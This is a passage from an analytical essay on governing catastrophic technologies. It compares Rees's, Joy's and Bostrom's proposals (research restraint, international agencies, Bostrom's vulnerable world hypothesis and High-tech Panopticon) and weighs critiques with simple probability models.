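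Physicists could offer better evidence in this case, because cosmic rays with far higher energies have been colliding throughout the galaxy without causing a disaster. Biologists have no comparable natural record for a designed virus. If the public held the riskiest pathogen research to the same standard, scientists could probably not meet it.

Rees nevertheless rejected Joy's remedy. In *Science in a Complex World*, a lecture at London's Guildhall in June 2004, he said that Joy advocated "fine-grained relinquishment", which Rees explained as giving up the dangerous science and going ahead with the rest. The phrase came from Kurzweil's reply to Joy. Rees objected that most discoveries can do both good and harm, and that researchers generally cannot foresee how their work will be used. The inventors of the laser did not expect surgeons to use it on eyes, and the discoverer of X-rays was not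 looking for a way to see through flesh. Two years later, in the Rotblat lecture, Rees called it naive to guard against nightmares by holding back the underlying science.

The argument from unforeseen uses is strong against closing a whole field, because nobody can tell in advance which results will matter, but much weaker against stopping a particular experiment whose danger is obvious beforehand. Rees accepted this. In the Guildhall lecture he wanted scientists to be circumspect about any experiment that could release a dangerous pathogen or create conditions unprecedented in nature, and said the risk of a worldwide catastrophe justified some constraints on research. Joy had also written of giving up only certain kinds of knowledge, so the two were closer than the word "naive" suggests.

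A Canadian experiment shows how hard it is to separate a risky experiment from risky knowledge. In 2018, a team in Edmonton reported synthesising the extinct horsepox virus, which implied that somebody could also make smallpox. In their New Statesman article, Rees and Pinker described, with apparent sympathy, the view that the team should not have published its findings even if the experiment was justified. Withholding a finding because others could misuse it is control at the source, close to what Joy and Kurzweil had proposed for the 1918 influenza genome.

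### A duty without an enforcer

Rotblat was Rees's model of a responsible scientist because he left the Manhattan Project when Germany no longer seemed likely to build a bomb and then campaigned for arms control into his nineties. Rotblat favoured a Hippocratic oath pledging scientists to use their talents for human benefit. Rees reported the idea in 2006 without endorsing it. He said scientists have a special responsibility, whether or not such an oath would have substance, because their ideas are the basis of new technology.

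Rees compared scientists to parents, who usually cannot control what happens to their grown-up children but are at fault if they do not care. In his view, scientists should forgo risky or unethical experiments, encourage beneficial uses of their discoveries, resist dangerous ones as far as they can, and warn the public about hazards. In the Guildhall lecture, he said that academics and independent entrepreneurs had a special obligation because they have more freedom than employees. Joy's whistleblowers, as employees, would have more to lose by speaking out.

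Rees did not want scientists to decide alone how society should use their work. In the 2014 paper, he asked for "scientific citizens" who would inform a wide public debate through campaigning, journalism or politics. He has repeatedly argued that politicians respond more to voters and the press than to their scientific advisers. Scientists in this role can influence those who make the rules but cannot stop a colleague themselves.

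A moratorium asks more of scientists than an oath, because they have to agree on which experiments to stop. The usual precedent is the agreement on gene splicing that molecular biologists reached at Asilomar, California, in 1975, which Dyson had praised. Rees found it encouraging, and in 2017 he said that the biologists had managed to enforce their guidelines. But by 2006 he already thought a similar agreement would be harder to reach, because the research community had become far larger and commercial pressure had made competition more intense. It would also have to cover the whole world. If one country alone imposed rules, its most dynamic researchers and companies would move to a more permissive one, which Rees said was already happening in stem cell research.

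A larger scientific community makes consensus and mutual observation harder, while competition rewards whoever breaks the agreement first. Even if every scientist in a country obeys its rules, the work can migrate and continue elsewhere. Governments could reduce the incentive to move by adopting the same rules, and companies that broke them could lose customers or insurance. None of these measures would restrain Rees's lone fanatic, who never belonged to the professional community that made the agreement.

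### As hard to enforce as the drug laws

Rees applied the same doubt to laws. In his original argument for the wager, which Ridley reprints, he wrote that even if all nations imposed effective regulations on dangerous technologies, active enforcement seemed as unlikely as it was for the drug laws. He repeated the comparison in the 2004 lecture. In *A Christmas message from Martin Rees* (2015), a lecture extract published in Prospect, he added the tax laws to the comparison and concluded that whatever can be done will be done by someone, somewhere.

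In the Rotblat lecture, Rees had warned against nearly the same claim, that anything technically possible will be done somewhere, whatever the laws say. He called this belief exceedingly dangerous whether it was true or false, because it leads to despair and discourages people from working for a safer world. By 2015 he was asserting it himself, although he did not accept the despairing conclusion. In *Curtains For Us All?*, he said that people could reduce the risk but not eliminate it. He and colleagues had set up a centre in Cambridge to study extreme risks, and he thought lowering the chance of one catastrophe by one part in a thousand would more than justify its work.

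A ban may prevent a great deal of harm even if, like the drug laws, it fails to eliminate what it prohibits. If police stopped 90 percent of drug offences, they would prevent roughly 90 percent of the damage. The calculation is different when a single offence could be a catastrophe. Suppose again that each of *n* people has a small independent probability *p* of causing one, and that enforcement stops a share *e* of attempts. The probability of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − (1 − (1 − *e*)*p*)^*n*.

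If there are ten thousand people and *p* is one in a thousand, enforcement that stops 90 percent of attempts lowers the probability of catastrophe from more than 99.9 percent to about 63 percent. With a thousand people, it lowers the probability from about 63 percent to about 10 percent. These inputs are invented, but they show that Rees's pessimism depends on how many people are both able and willing to do the harm. Imperfect enforcement could remove most of the danger if Pinker is right that there are very few such people, but even excellent enforcement may leave a substantial risk if technology gives millions the ability.

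The comparison has other limits. Drug laws have to contend with millions of paying customers, whereas there is no such market for pandemics. Professional researchers also depend on grants, laboratories and journals, so governments can influence them without having to detect forbidden experiments. In 2014 the US government stopped funding "gain-of-function" experiments of the kind that had made an influenza virus more virulent and more transmissible, although it relaxed the ban in 2017.

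Rees's comparison with drug laws is too optimistic in one respect, because dealers sell repeatedly, which gives the police many chances to catch them, while a lone attacker may need to succeed only once. Tax laws are a better comparison for researchers who move abroad, since companies also move their profits to countries with easier rules.

### What Rees predicted and what he recommended

A government that cannot enforce rules on everyone might turn to mass surveillance. The Independent's reviewer thought Rees had proposed something like this in his 2003 book, and complained that it offered few solutions beyond narrowing the gap between rich and poor and preparing to tolerate surveillance formerly found only in police states. Rees did expect less privacy, but his later statements do not ask people to accept a police state.

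In the Rotblat lecture he said that the risk would be hard to eliminate even with very intrusive surveillance. In *The Next Half-Century* (2008), a lecture to the Ditchley Foundation, he wondered whether the balance between privacy and intrusion would shift. He added, as a slightly frivolous comment, that the way young people shared intimate details on Facebook suggested there would be surprisingly little resistance. In the 2014 paper he described intrusive universal surveillance as unpalatable, though he now implied that it might eliminate risks that other measures could not.

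Rees came closest to a recommendation in his 2015 article. He predicted that technology would worsen the tension between freedom, privacy and security. He expected new monitoring methods, such as wearable devices and neutron beams, to be less annoying than present security checks, but said that this did not make people relaxed about their intrusiveness. He proposed giving monitoring techniques and vaccines priority over the technologies that make them necessary. This is differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that protection arrives first. He wanted monitoring tools to be ready, but did not say whom governments should monitor or within what legal limits. All these statements date from after the book, so they cannot establish what he meant in 2003, but they show that he regarded mass surveillance as a drawback and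 for a time doubted that it would work.

Rees was more definite about institutions. In the same article he argued that countries must monitor and regulate almost all of these dangers internationally, either through agreements or stronger global agencies resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and the World Health Organization (WHO). In *On the Future*, a 2018 Carnegie Council interview, Rees was asked whether nations should give up sovereignty to such bodies. He replied that health, energy and water might need them, but he was unsure how effectively anyone could enforce the rules for biotechnology. He was firmer in his 2022 book *If Science Is to Save Us*, where, according to The Irish Times, he argued that nations must be willing to cede some sovereignty to expert international bodies to regulate dangerous technologies. He and Pinker had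 also called in 2021 for better security and independent monitoring at laboratories that study lethal pathogens.

The four questions about coercion have different answers for the duty he places on scientists and for the institutions he wants.

| | Scientists' special responsibility | International agencies and laboratory monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Whom it binds** | Scientists who accept it | States that cede authority, and laboratories under their law |
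| **Consent** | Needed from each scientist | Needed from states; not specified for laboratories |
| **What somebody watches** | Nothing in particular | Work on lethal pathogens and other dangerous technologies |
| **What happens on refusal** | Disapproval at most | No stated penalty |

Rees was therefore asking for more than self-regulation, and his institutions would limit states as well as scientists. He did not explain what would happen to a country that refused to give up sovereignty and kept its dangerous laboratories. In *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond* (2019), an address to the American Philosophical Society, he predicted that governments would restrain some kinds of experiments but doubted that they could enforce the restrictions worldwide.

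The IAEA model that Rees chose is also hard to apply outside nuclear technology. In the interview with Tucker, he said that the agency can monitor compliance with nuclear regulation, but that rules for biotechnology and cyberspace will be harder to enforce because neither requires conspicuous special-purpose facilities. An agency for biology could still inspect the many hundreds of laboratories that study and modify dangerous pathogens, and might prevent accidents there. But it would have little chance of finding one person working with ordinary equipment in a place nobody had thought to inspect. To guard against such a person, Rees offered the hope of a society with fewer disaffected people, protective technology that arrives in time, and surveillance, which he found unpalatable.

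## Nick Bostrom, 2019: preventive policing and global governance

Rees feared a lone attacker whom no inspector could find, but he disliked the surveillance that might catch one. Bostrom asks what it would take to stop every such attacker. He concludes that states would need to be able to watch everybody, and that some authority would need to be able to make every state do so. He derives both requirements from a hypothesis about what people may one day invent.

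### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

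Loosely stated, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In its exact form, it says that continued technological development will sooner or later give people capabilities with which civilization is almost bound to be devastated, unless the world has moved far enough away from its present order. Bostrom calls that order the semi-anarchic default condition, and it has three features:

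- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes the act.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are involved.
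- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states pursue money, power, status or comfort. A few, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50 percent lasting over a decade. In 2019, 15 percent of the population of about 7.7 billion was nearly 1.2 billion people. As a share of the population, this is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less in the Great Depression.

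Bostrom deliberately set the threshold below extinction, but wanted the harm to be great enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic changes in the world order. He thought that even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. He therefore chose the threshold with the remedy in mind, and that remedy already appears in the "unless" clause, so a reader may wonder how much of the conclusion is built into the definition.

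### A bomb made of glass, metal and a battery

An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, instead discovers that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

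Szilard first tries to keep the discovery secret among scientists, as he did in reality. Few of his colleagues will stop publishing unless he tells them why they should, but telling them spreads the knowledge he wants to contain. Physics also continues to advance, until any inventive science student can work out the method.

He then persuades the United States government to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. Universities close their physics departments, and the unemployed physicists wonder what the secret is. Some of them work it out and share it with friends to impress them. Someone who opposes the ban may publish the secret in protest. Even if nobody in the United States talks, scientists abroad will make the same discovery.

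In Bostrom's optimistic version, the authorities try to remove the ingredients for nuclear weapons after a few cities have been destroyed. Civilization cannot do without metal, so they confiscate glass and batteries. They pay informants, raid homes, monitor people continuously and immediately execute anyone who has forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, societies break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

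Scientists fail in this story because they cannot stop others from repeating a discovery, and the research ban fails because one leak anywhere is enough. But Bostrom stipulated that the ingredients are everywhere, that one person can use them and that no defence exists. The story therefore shows that such a technology would overwhelm both scientists and lawmakers, but not that one is physically possible. Nielsen (2023), a scientist at the Astera Institute, gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* points out that the electricity equivalent of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only around $50,000. Energy is therefore not what makes nuclear weapons expensive, and people are safe from cheap ones largely because the known methods need rare materials.

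### Four kinds of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" represents only one way in which a technology could devastate civilization. Bostrom distinguishes four, according to who does the damage and why.

| Type | Who does the damage | Why they do it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | Responsible people using a new technology | They do not know about a hidden danger | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the Earth into strange matter |
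| **1** | Individuals or small groups | They want destruction, and it has become easy | "Easy nukes" |
| **2a** | States or other powerful actors | They gain by using a devastating capability | "Safe first strike": a nuclear attacker can escape retaliation |
| **2b** | A great many ordinary people | Each gains from doing slight damage, which adds up | "Worse global warming": the climate is far more sensitive to emissions |

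A technology can be harder to use and still count as Type 1 if each use does more damage. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions, Bostrom expects civilization would probably fall within a few years. He notes that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

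By the mid-1960s each superpower could retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because its enemy could not find all its missile submarines. In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, submarines are easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, so whichever side attacks first comes out relatively unscathed. Fear of the other side could then start a war that neither side wants. In his "worse global warming" scenario, temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about three, although no individual driver or factory makes a noticeable difference.

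Bostrom illustrates the danger of honest error with Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. Scientists had predicted a yield of 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would not contribute. During the Manhattan Project, physicists had also calculated whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and luckily they got the answer right. A disaster counts as Type 0 only if the people involved would have been willing to go ahead even if they had been well coordinated. If they took a known risk because they feared a rival would get there first, it belongs to Type 2a.

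No single remedy works for every type of vulnerability in Bostrom's typology. Watching individuals would not prevent a superpower from attacking, and Bostrom thinks it might make wars worse, since the bloodiest ones depended on states that were good at taxing and conscripting their people. His remedies are also poorly suited to honest errors. If even well-coordinated people would choose to run a dangerous experiment because they misjudged the risk, neither the police nor a world authority would have a reason to stop it. Only a better assessment of the risk would help, as Rees wanted for particle accelerators.

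### Ruling out the milder remedies

According to the hypothesis, devastation is likely if technological development continues and the world order stays as it is. Bostrom considers four possible ways to prevent it: restrict development, change people's motives, make preventive policing extremely effective, or establish effective global governance. He finds the first two too weak, which leaves policing and governance.

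Bostrom calls general relinquishment of technology "exceedingly unpromising". He defines technology so broadly that it includes scientific ideas and ways of organising people, so giving it up would mean ending nearly all inventive activity worldwide. He thinks the resulting permanent stagnation would be an existential catastrophe. Joy wanted to give up only certain kinds of knowledge, so this argument does not refute him, and Bostrom agrees with him about particular cases. He tells researchers not to work on biological weapons, laser methods that would make uranium easier to enrich, or techniques that would let one person alter the Earth's climate.

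He puts this advice under the principle of differential technological development, which he proposed in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. Like Rees, he wants protective tools, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks, to come first. The principle can be useful even if every possible technology will eventually arrive, because the order of arrival matters.

Bostrom also answers the scientist who says that someone else will make the discovery anyway. If that scientist's work made no difference to the date of the discovery, it would be a waste of money. If it does make a difference, even a month's delay may be valuable when each month without defences is dangerous. This is a good reply to Rees's remark that whatever can be done will be done by someone, somewhere. But the principle cannot provide lasting safety if protection is always much harder to develop than the weapon.

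Bostrom thinks that changing motives would reduce the Type 1 risk only slightly. Only the apocalyptic residual wants the destruction, and he estimates that halving this group would plausibly cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. He does not show a calculation, but one follows from his assumptions. Let *R* be the number of people who are able and willing to attack, and *N* the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization. Devastation follows if *R* is at least as large as *N*. Nobody knows *N* in advance, so Bostrom spreads the probability roughly evenly across orders of magnitude, which makes a value between 1 and 10 about as likely as one between 10 and 100.

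If *N* could lie anywhere from 1 to 10^*k*, the probability that *R* attackers are enough is log₁₀(*R*)/*k* for any *R* in that range. Halving *R* lowers this probability by log₁₀(2)/*k*, or about 0.30/*k*, which is 10 percentage points when *k* is 3 and 5 points when *k* is 6. Bostrom imagines that each attacker might be able to kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive. Killing 1.2 billion people would then take between one and 1,200 attackers, so *k* is about 3 and halving *R* lowers the probability by about 10 points.

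These are percentage points, so the proportional benefit is larger when the risk is smaller. With *k* at 6 and a thousand potential attackers, the risk is 50 percent, and halving their number lowers it to 45 percent, a tenth less. By the same arithmetic, police who stop 90 percent of attackers lower the risk by 1/*k*, which is only 33 points when *k* is 3 and 17 points when *k* is 6. This is why Bostrom demands policing that hardly ever fails.

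It is also hard to change people's motives enough to prevent disaster from the other types of vulnerability. Suppose people can gain a small share of their income by doing something that devastates civilization if half the world does it. Bostrom guesses that a gain of less than 1 percent might tempt half the population. Even if people became so much more altruistic that tempting them took twice the gain, they would avoid disaster only if the gain was between 1 and 2 percent. He is more hopeful about Type 2a, where it might be enough to make a few powerful states more peaceful.

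Bostrom thinks ordinary precautions fail for similar reasons. Secrecy only delays rediscovery, and scientists' attempts to censor themselves appear to have been half-hearted and ineffective, though he admits that successful attempts might leave no public record. Restricting materials is useless if the ingredients are already widely available. The threat of punishment does not deter someone who is willing to die.

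Bostrom's case for ruling out other remedies is less decisive than it looks. He wants a general solution, so he rejects any remedy that would fail against some possible black ball. Vaccines fail by that standard too, but several partial remedies together might remove most of the actual risk, and he does not estimate how much. He also compares modest changes in motives with "extremely effective" policing, although extremely effective moral education would also work. His best defence is that surveillance technology is improving quickly, while nobody knows how to rid every person of the wish to destroy.

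### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what sufficient policing might look like. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software interprets the recordings in real time. If it detects suspicious activity, it sends the recordings to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or dispatch the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and machines monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the full range of ways people could use the system.

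Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world GDP. For 7.7 billion people, the total would be about $1.08 trillion a year. World GDP in 2019 was roughly $88 trillion at market exchange rates, which puts the total at about 1.2 percent. The claim holds only if GDP is adjusted for purchasing power, which values goods and services at comparable prices across countries. World GDP was then roughly $135 trillion, and the total about 0.8 percent of it. This adjustment is reasonable for officers' wages, but less so for chips and cameras, which countries buy at world prices.

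The difference is too small to affect the argument. More importantly, $140 is an assumption about future costs, not an estimate of what the system would cost to build. The cost would also burden poor countries more than the average suggests. In a country with a GDP of $1,000 per person, the tags would consume 14 percent of GDP, so rich countries would have to finance the surveillance of poor ones.

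False alarms are a more serious problem, because almost everybody is innocent. Let *b* be the share of people who are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous people whom a test flags, and *f* the share of innocent people whom it flags. The probability that a flagged person is dangerous is then *sb*/(*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At exactly one in a million, a world of 8 billion has 8,000 such people. A test that flags 99 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else would flag 7,920 dangerous people and about 80 million innocent ones, so a flagged person would have roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. The test would also miss 80 dangerous people. Civilization might survive them if each could destroy one city, but if any one of them could destroy the world, the test would provide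 almost no protection.

The numbers weigh especially heavily against a cruder policy that Bostrom mentions as an extreme possibility. States without universal monitoring might imprison people in advance whenever "unreliable indicators" suggest a greater than 1 percent probability that they will attempt to destroy a city. He expects that the loss of a few great cities would create strong public support for imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To achieve even this ratio, the test could flag only about one innocent person in 10,000, and the world would still imprison 800,000 innocent people. An indicator that raises the probability from one in a million to 1 percent must be about 10,000 times as common among plotters as among other people, and few unreliable indicators are that informative.

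The Panopticon handles false alarms better, because an officer can look at the video before anyone is arrested. If the software wrongly flagged each person once every hundred days, it would produce 80 million false alarms a day. If each officer reviewed 50 a day, 1.6 million officers could check them all, which is a large but possible workforce.

Deciding what counts as suspicious would be harder. Bostrom acknowledges that prevention depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from permitted behaviour. Camera footage can show someone assembling glass, metal and a battery, but in a biology laboratory it may show the same movements whether the scientist is making a vaccine or a weapon. This is Joy's verification problem, and more cameras do not solve it unless the system can also identify what the experiment is for.

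### Compelling states

Preventive policing fails if one country refuses to do it. Bostrom imagines a biological "black ball", a technology that would let a single person start a pandemic that kills billions. A state that declined to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares such a state, even if otherwise well governed, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. If a nuclear first strike became safe for the attacker, a world authority could order states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and could check compliance as intrusively as necessary. Alternatively, it could keep an arsenal of its own to deter cheating.

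The authority would not have to be democratic or even fully legitimate. Bostrom writes that, so far as the hypothesis is concerned, a single superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on the rest of the world in an emergency would in theory be sufficient. He says little in 2019 about how anyone would force an unwilling state to comply.

He had been more explicit in the 2002 paper, which has a section on pre-emptive action. In its main example, a laboratory has just built a machine that can assemble almost anything atom by atom. Plans for self-replicating devices that could destroy the biosphere may already be on the internet, and nobody has a defence. Bostrom hoped that most countries would accept thorough monitoring and temporary limits on the machines. A country that refused would first face pressure, and then force or the threat of force. He argued that deciding to continue without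 sufficient regulation "must be interpreted as an act of aggression", even if the country had not attacked anyone. He thought the intervention should be no greater than necessary, and that compensating the country's people might be appropriate.

This passage complicates the idea that the remedies became steadily more coercive. Bostrom published it two years after Joy's essay and thanked Joy in the acknowledgments for discussions. It concerns a particular technology, but the remedies it considers include war. In the same paper, Bostrom found a strong initial case for developing surveillance technology, provided that citizens could also watch the agencies watching them.

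Pre-emption also needs reliable knowledge of what other countries are doing. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. A government that treats another country's research as aggression could make the same mistake.

Bostrom's remedies are more coercive than Joy's or Rees's, in large part because he specifies what should happen to those who refuse to comply and they did not.

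| | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| **Whom it binds** | Everyone | Every state |
| **Consent** | Not needed | Not needed, though states might agree |
| **What somebody watches** | Whatever people do, say and type | Weapons programmes, and whether each state polices its own population |
| **What happens on refusal** | Warnings, then arrest or another penalty | Compulsion, which in the 2002 paper includes military force |

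### Building the system before anyone needs it

Bostrom argues that there may not be time to establish preventive policing and global governance after a black ball appears. The superpowers lived for decades with an obvious risk of nuclear annihilation but achieved only limited disarmament. International agreements take years to negotiate, and a surveillance system would take years to build. But the warning could be very short. A leading laboratory might publish a paper one week, and the next week a blogger might explain how anybody could use the result for mass destruction.

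Bostrom therefore suggests that states could build the capacity in advance without coming close to using it fully. He admits that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", even if nobody intended to use the system that way. His timetable creates a second difficulty. If the warning comes only hours or days ahead, the tags must already be in people's homes and people must be used to wearing them, so the system would be hard to distinguish from one that is already running.

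Bostrom thinks it might be prudent to begin with much smaller steps, mostly in biotechnology. Governments could track important materials and equipment, monitor scientists in certain laboratories, check the backgrounds of staff and require suppliers to know their customers. They could also license amateur genetic engineers and leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. He recommends better protection for whistleblowers, which Joy also wanted, and a stronger Biological Weapons Convention. These measures would bind a small group of people who have chosen to work with dangerous materials. Bostrom warns that they would protect against only some black balls, and perhaps only temporarily.

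Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He calls the case for surveillance and global governance a *pro tanto* reason, meaning a reason in favour that others may outweigh. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Futurism inferred from his appearance at a TED conference that he would prefer constant monitoring to the end of civilization, but also quoted him on the "huge downsides and indeed massive risks" of both remedies.

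That probability is hard to estimate. Nielsen points out that the Vulnerable World Hypothesis is not testable in the usual sense, because it concerns all future technologies and how they interact. If a cheap invention wiped people out, it would show that the world was not safe, but nobody would be left to learn from it. However many inventions turned out to be harmless, a later one could still be catastrophic. Nielsen contrasts the hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which technology is extremely unlikely to make such a catastrophe nearly inevitable, even in today's world order. He thinks many technology enthusiasts assume the friendly view without arguing for it.

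### Tyranny, and the people it would radicalise

Bostrom accepts that the wrong people could take over the system. Surveillance could help despots suppress rebellion, and a captured world government might permanently prevent political progress. He replies that good design could reduce the danger, for example by requiring several independent parties to approve the system's use and by showing officials only the information they need. He adds that starting carefully in calm times might prevent a worse system from being built in a panic.

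The dispute depends on four quantities: *d*, the probability of devastation without the system; *r*, the share of that risk the system removes; *t*, the probability that it leads to lasting tyranny; and *h*, the badness of such tyranny compared with devastation. Considering these harms alone, the system is worth building only if *d* × *r* is greater than *t* × *h*. If the risk of devastation is 10 percent, the system removes four fifths of it, and tyranny is as bad as devastation, then a chance of tyranny above 8 percent is too high. Bostrom gives none of these numbers, so he cannot establish that anyone should build the system.

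Nielsen is more hopeful that people could design what he calls "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks and guarantee at least as much liberty as people have today. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. He also notes that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, so there should be obvious ways to improve them. These examples give limited reassurance about a worldwide system, because nobody could leave it the way customers can leave Apple. Courts and journalists can investigate an intelligence agency, but if a worldwide system had been captured, its operators would be watching them as well.

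Surveillance might also create more attackers. Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, argues in his reply, *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance leads to repression, repression produces more people who want to destroy civilization, and their number seems to justify more surveillance. He recommends limiting totalitarian movements and deradicalising their followers and victims.

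A novel can illustrate this mechanism but cannot show how common it is. The calculation about halving the residual also applies to doubling it. On Bostrom's assumptions, twice as many potential attackers would raise the risk by only 5 to 10 percentage points, and a very effective system might more than offset that increase. For the same reason, deradicalisation would achieve little unless it reached nearly everyone. The vicious circle is a stronger objection to mediocre surveillance, which could anger many people and still miss some of them.

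Ćirković does not accuse Bostrom of promoting tyranny for its own sake. He thinks Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, misunderstood Bostrom on this point, because the danger that the 2019 paper's measures pose to liberty grows only in proportion to the threat they address.

### Is destruction getting easier?

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubted the urgency. He had seen no data series showing that guns, germs, computer hacking and other tools let small groups do more and more damage, as people in the technology world were warning. He quoted the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who had claimed in 2012 that one person working alone could kill no more people than 200 or 2,000 years earlier. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, had plotted an index of weapons' lethality. It rose extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle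 and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

This is a better objection to Rees than to Bostrom. Rees claimed that technology was already giving individuals the power of states, so the missing trend counts against him. Bostrom's hypothesis is about a future discovery, which might come without any earlier trend. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, said that the atomic bomb would never go off. His knowledge of earlier explosives was of very little help in judging nuclear fission. Still, if small groups have not become more destructive so far, there is less reason to think that a black ball is close, and so less reason to accept the risks of surveillance now.

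Bostrom said almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger governance because he thought people already knew them. Hanson objected to this too, arguing that if a scholar looks for new advantages of governance in the far future, someone should look equally hard for new disadvantages. He also cited the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law". People can invent extreme but unlikely scenarios that support less governance as easily as ones that support more, and weighing them against each other may be very hard.

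This is a fair criticism of how people might use the paper. Bostrom acknowledges that he has examined mainly one side, but readers given a detailed account of nuclear ruin and a brief list of political dangers may not weigh them equally. Hanson did not reject governance altogether, but he thought the priority should be to improve institutions so that people could gain the benefits without the harms.

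### Looking into the urn

Ćirković raises a different objection. He argues that invention is unlike drawing unseen balls from an urn, because researchers often have some idea where their work is leading. The three features of the semi-anarchic condition all concern what people do after a dangerous technology exists, but he thinks it makes more sense to control the process of invention. He proposes a map of possible technologies and their connections, like the technology trees in strategy games, which researchers could use to find black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares the task to repairing a car, which looks hopeless to most drivers but not to a mechanic who knows how the parts fit together.

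The objection is partly unfair, because Bostrom modifies the urn himself when he discusses differential technological development. He imagines balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour, and elastic bands that link some balls so that drawing one pulls out others. But he does not return to these changes when he argues for policing, where they matter. If scientists can recognise most black balls early, their own restraint may prevent much of the harm that he wants surveillance to prevent.

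A map of the worst possible inventions would be dangerous, because it would also help someone who wants to make one. Nielsen gives the example of Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, who told the writer John McPhee that there was a very simple way to make a crude bomb but refused to describe it. After reading the interview, the physicist Peter Zimmerman worked out a design. If merely knowing that something is possible can help people find it, somebody would have to keep parts of the map secret, which returns to Szilard's dilemma. Somebody would also have to stop people from making the inventions on the map, since a ball stays in the urn only if everybody leaves it there.

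Defenders of Enlightenment values, here meaning political liberty and free technological progress, draw the opposite conclusion from the urn. They argue that people should draw more balls, and faster, because many dangerous inventions have antidotes, such as vaccines for engineered diseases. Speed can help. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives ten years before its antidote and carries a constant annual hazard of 0.1. The chance of surviving the gap is e^−1, or about 37 percent. If all research goes twice as fast, the gap shrinks to five years and the chance rises to about 61 percent. But speed does not help if someone attacks within days or if no antidote exists, and it may do harm if laws and institutions cannot keep up with research.

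Their doubts about world government are harder to answer. A state that had to keep control of the whole planet would have strong reasons to develop dangerous weapons itself, and Bostrom suggests that a world authority might keep nuclear weapons. Governments also often fail to solve problems they have the power to solve. Many could tax pollution within their borders but subsidise fossil fuels instead. Bostrom writes that with effective global governance the solution to a safe first strike "becomes trivial", because the authority forbids it. An authority with that much power could also forbid the wrong things, or decide that a dangerous technology was too useful to give up.

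## Researchers who restrained themselves, from nuclear fission to mirror life

Bostrom thought scientists' attempts to censor themselves had been half-hearted and ineffective. Rees thought molecular biologists had restrained themselves in the 1970s but doubted they could do so again. Researchers have made enough such attempts since 1939 to test both opinions. The attempts differ in how many people could have broken the agreement, how much they stood to gain by breaking it, and what would have happened to them afterwards.

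### The fission papers

In January 1939 physicists learned that German chemists had split the uranium nucleus. Nobody yet knew whether each split, or fission, released enough neutrons to split further nuclei and so start a chain reaction. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose laboratory was likely to look for these neutrons, and suggested that physicists might have to keep the answer out of the journals.

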